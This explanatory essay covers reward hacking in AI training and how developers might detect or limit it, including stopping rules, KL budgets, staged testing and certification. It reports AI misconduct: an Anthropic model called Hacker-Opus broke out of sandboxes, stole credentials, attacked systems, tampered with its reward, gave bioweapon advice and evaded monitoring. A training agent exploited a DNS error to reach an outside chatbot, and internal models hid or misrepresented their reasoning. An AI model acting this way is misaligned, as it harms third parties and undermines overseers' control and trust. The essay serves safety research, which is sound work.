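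A developer could instead try to extrapolate the number of new kinds of exploit that each model introduces. For each model, it would record which kinds no weaker model had used, relying on people to examine high-scoring rollouts that the detectors had passed. If each of the last four models had introduced two or three new kinds, the developer should expect the next one to introduce some as well. It could test this method by predicting the count for its strongest existing model from the weaker ones. The count would depend on how finely the developer divided exploits into kinds and how carefully people had looked. Even with an accurate forecast, the developer would learn only that its reward probably allowed two or three unknown kinds of exploit, and would not know what to repair.

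## Can the asymmetry be kept by holding the policy back?

A developer that can't make its tester stronger can limit the policy instead. It can stop training early, retest the reward frequently during training, or train only policies weaker than its best model.

Stopping early helps because it limits how much the policy searches, but it is difficult to know when to stop. In the earlier example, where an exploit turns up once per million rollouts, the policy has a 22% chance of producing it within ten training steps and a 92% chance within a hundred.

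### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule that provably prevents overoptimization if the developer knows roughly how wrong the reward is. As in Skalse and colleagues' theorem, each policy is a point η that records how often the policy takes each action in each state, and each reward function has a fixed direction. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides.

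Suppose the directions of the reward and the true objective are less than 90° apart. Training that starts inside the region first moves straight along the reward's direction, which also improves the true objective. When it reaches a side of the region, it has to turn and follow that side. Each turn takes it further from the reward's direction, and it may eventually start to lower the true objective.

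The rule requires an upper bound, θ, on the angle between the reward and the true objective. If a training step is at an angle φ to the reward, its angle to the true objective is at most φ + θ. The step therefore can't do harm as long as φ + θ is no more than 90°. The reward gained per unit of change in behaviour is proportional to cos φ, so training can safely continue while

(J₁(πᵢ₊₁) − J₁(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ ≥ sin θ × ‖R₁‖.

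The left side is the ratio of the gain in expected reward to the distance the policy moved. ‖R₁‖ is the largest possible value of this ratio (leaving out any part of the reward that no policy can affect). A developer that trusts its reward to within 10° can continue until the ratio falls to 17% of this maximum. At 30° it has to stop at 50%, and at 60° at 87%.

The guarantee doesn't require a tester. It holds for a comparison between any two policies, so it also covers sudden changes of strategy like the one in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation.

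Karwowski and colleagues tried the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and branching trees. Without the rule, true performance rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented all of these falls, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops training as soon as any objective within θ of the reward could get worse, even if the true objective is still improving.

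Setting θ too high only stops training earlier than necessary, but setting it too low can be as bad as unlimited training. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgments or from the data used to learn the reward, but experts can only judge behaviour that somebody has shown them. If nobody has yet seen an agent submit a lookup table instead of a compiler, the reward and the experts will seem to agree, and the estimate of θ will be too low. The developer therefore still needs a good tester to find such behaviour before setting θ.

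The rule is also hard to apply to a coding agent, which almost never encounters exactly the same state twice. Karwowski and colleagues say a developer could approximate η from rollouts, though this may take a lot of compute and the estimate may be noisy.

### How much optimization the data can support

For reward models learned from human or AI preferences, developers can also use the amount of training data to decide where to stop. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates the best achievable improvement to M, the number of pairwise comparisons of answers in the training data, and K, the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows.

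They treat the true reward of each possible answer as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which a fraction p are relevant to a given prompt. The data can therefore help the policy choose among about 2pM answers. On average, the best of m draws from a bell curve is at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. A budget of K nats allows about as much selection as picking the best of eᴷ draws. The tighter of these limits applies:

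gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K close to ln(pM). If K is much smaller, the developer gives up improvement that the data could have supported, and if it is much larger, the extra optimization has no data to guide it and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The table shows where the two limits in the formula meet.

| Comparisons (M) | Budget if every answer is relevant (p = 1) | Budget if 1% are relevant (p = 0.01) |
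|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.1 nats |
| 300,000 | 13.3 nats | 8.7 nats |
| 30 million | 17.9 nats | 13.3 nats |

More data helps slowly. To double the maximum gain, a developer would have to increase 2pM from, say, a thousand to a trillion.

In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true objective, much as in Gao and colleagues' work. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true score each could achieve. For the smallest, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, while one based on log M explained 99.0%. The square root had a clearer advantage for the larger reward models.

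Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 samples, or about 8 nats, and approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting the same samples, without training a policy. Their formula gives an upper bound on the gain but doesn't predict how much damage a policy does beyond the budget, and a developer can't measure p directly. The formula also doesn't apply to test suites, because they aren't learned from comparisons.

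A cap on KL divergence is a weak defence against rare exploits anyway, because the divergence is an average over all answers. Raising the frequency of a behaviour from r to q requires at least

q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)) nats.

If an exploit starts out in one in a million answers, a budget of 8.7 nats allows the policy to use it in about 67% of answers, and even a budget of 1 nat allows nearly 10%. A developer can therefore set a sensible budget for the reward model as a whole and still end up with a policy that uses one exploit in most of its answers.

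### Training in stages

A developer that doesn't know when to stop training can pause repeatedly. It trains the policy for a while, has the latest checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) attack the reward, fixes the flaws the checkpoint finds, and resumes training.

In the earlier example, an exploit starts at a rate of one in ten million rollouts and becomes twice as common every 20 steps. Training again lasts 100 steps, and the developer can run 3 million test attempts in total. The table compares ways of dividing these attempts, assuming that each checkpoint produces the exploit at the same rate as the policy at that point in training.

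| Tests during the run | Attempts per test | Tester finds the exploit first | Policy finds it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at the start | 3,000,000 | 26% | 66% |
| 2, every 50 steps | 1,500,000 | 49% | 47% |
| 5, every 20 steps | 600,000 | 54% | 45% |
| 10, every 10 steps | 300,000 | 54% | 45% |

In this example, dividing the run into stages roughly doubles the tester's chances for the same number of attempts, because the later tests use a more capable model. But ten stages are no better than five. By then the tester has nearly the same ability as the policy and makes only slightly more attempts (3 million, compared with about 2.5 million in training). To do much better, the tester needs another advantage, such as instructions to cheat or access to the grader's code.

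The calculation assumes that the exploit becomes more common gradually. Suppose instead that the policy can't produce it until just after step 50, and then produces it once in every thousand rollouts. With a test every 20 steps, a search using the checkpoint from step 40 finds nothing, however long it runs. The policy then produces the exploit about 25 times per step, or about 250 times before the test at step 60. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments with a small model, some patterns took hold after fewer than 250 rewarded appearances.

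If the developer tested every five steps, the policy would produce the exploit about 125 times before the next test. The developer would still find it too late to prevent its first use, but would have less training to discard. Anthropic discarded training in this way when it rolled back three days of a run. Choosing a recipe in which hacking spreads slowly, as Deng and colleagues did with their simulator, gives the developer more time to catch it.

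A developer should also keep some earlier checkpoints as testers, because they behave in more varied ways than a policy that has settled on one exploit.

Pauses between stages are also a natural time for a broader safety review. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

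### Testing with unreleased models

A developer can keep its strongest model as a tester, so that most of its other models have a stronger model to test their rewards. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an article for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than those they have released. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other mathematical results. Developers could use such models to stress-test the rewards for their next public model before its training begins.

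If a policy is going to be released, holding it back could give its testers the ability advantage that a frontier policy's testers lack. Only the strongest model would still have to train on rewards that no stronger model had tested. But the problem returns with each generation, because the strongest model's successor would again be the most capable model available.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates three stages at which such a policy could do damage: research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm.

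OpenAI also has groups of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated training systems. This tests one part of the reward, since an agent that gets out can fetch answers from elsewhere. On September 20, 2026, an agent training on a search task exploited a configuration error in the system that translates internet names into addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, but that two and a half hours passed before the company stopped the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers.

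Using the strongest model as a tester has its own risks. Sources told Mills that the internal models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. Such a model might deliberately leave out some exploits when a developer asks it to find and explain weaknesses in the developer's training systems.

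Keeping the strongest model unreleased limits who can use it, but employees may still use it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In OpenAI's internal deployment stage, models can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure.

### What missed exploits can cost

In research published in August 2026, Anthropic deliberately left exploits in training to see what would happen. It trained a model called Hacker-Opus, in the same class as its large Opus models, on 80 of its own reinforcement learning environments. It chose environments that a model had already hacked in a real training run or that reviewers had found hackable.

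Hacker-Opus learned to do much more than exploit those 80 environments. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked internal systems and outside companies' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it read notes from an earlier agent that had rejected an attack on the AI company Hugging Face on ethical grounds. Hacker-Opus checked that the target seemed real and attacked it anyway. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward function, gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat.

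The researchers found no evidence that the model misbehaved in other ways, such as by trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the task at hand. It seemed aligned when there was no obvious grader or when misbehaving could not earn it more reward. It seemed to aim for a high score on the current task and would do a great deal of harm to get one.

The checkpoint from before this training never carried out an unauthorized attack in the same simulations. That difference alone could be due to either the hackable environments or the additional reinforcement learning. But several of Anthropic's public models also went through extensive reinforcement learning and misbehaved less. Hackable environments are therefore the most likely cause, although Anthropic doesn't consider them the only cause of misalignment in its models.

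Anthropic knew about all 80 flaws in advance and used them together, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm one undetected exploit would do. A developer might also miss the resulting misalignment, because ordinary tests of behaviour gave little sign of it in Hacker-Opus. In its later study of real incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

### Can a developer certify a reward?

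Given these drawbacks, a developer would like to certify that a reward has no exploits left. The argument against this is that a developer can make exploits harder to reach but can never eliminate them. Training reinforces whatever scores highly, so if an exploit scores higher than honest work, the exploit is the real maximum, and training can at best settle on honest work for a time. Each repair closes one route to a higher score, but longer and more open-ended tasks offer many new routes, and more capable policies explore more of them.

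A grader as capable as the policy wouldn't fully solve the problem, because it would lack information about what people would accept. Decisions about that are limited, while the policy can collect as many scores as the developer can pay for. In a new and ambiguous case, there may be no right verdict until somebody decides on one.

This argument is most convincing for unlimited optimization, and a real training run ends long before that. Making an exploit harder to reach may be enough if training ends before the policy finds it. Much of the remaining risk may also come from faults that a developer can fix. Anthropic found that environments that are vulnerable to cheating, or impossible to solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. A policy given an impossible task can earn reward only by cheating, so a developer can check that each task has an honest solution.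 The developer can also let the policy report a task as impossible, and reward the report only if a separate check confirms it.

A developer can also issue a narrower certificate, recording that a particular tester found no exploit in a stated number of attempts, and commit to stopping training before the policy has searched much further. The certificate would expire if training continued past that limit or the policy became much more capable than the tester. It could still be wrong if the policy's behavior changed suddenly at some threshold. OpenAI describes fully argued safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

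### The price of restraint

Holding a policy back means giving up either capability, as Karwowski and colleagues' rule does, or time. For a frontier developer, the main drawback is delay, though the recent pauses were mostly responses to security incidents, not failed tests of rewards. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained how new safeguards were affecting the pace of its work. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest model intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted that OpenAI had given no date for resuming that run. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still awaiting manual review at the end of August.

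A developer that holds back alone may also lose customers and staff to competitors, and holding back does nothing to improve the rewards those competitors train on. Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly.

Both companies also want other developers to join any slowdown. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by AI companies and for government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier. Anthropic wants a lawful mechanism that outsiders can verify. Any such agreement would have to cover training as well as releases, because otherwise companies could keep training their strongest internal models on rewards that no stronger model had tested.
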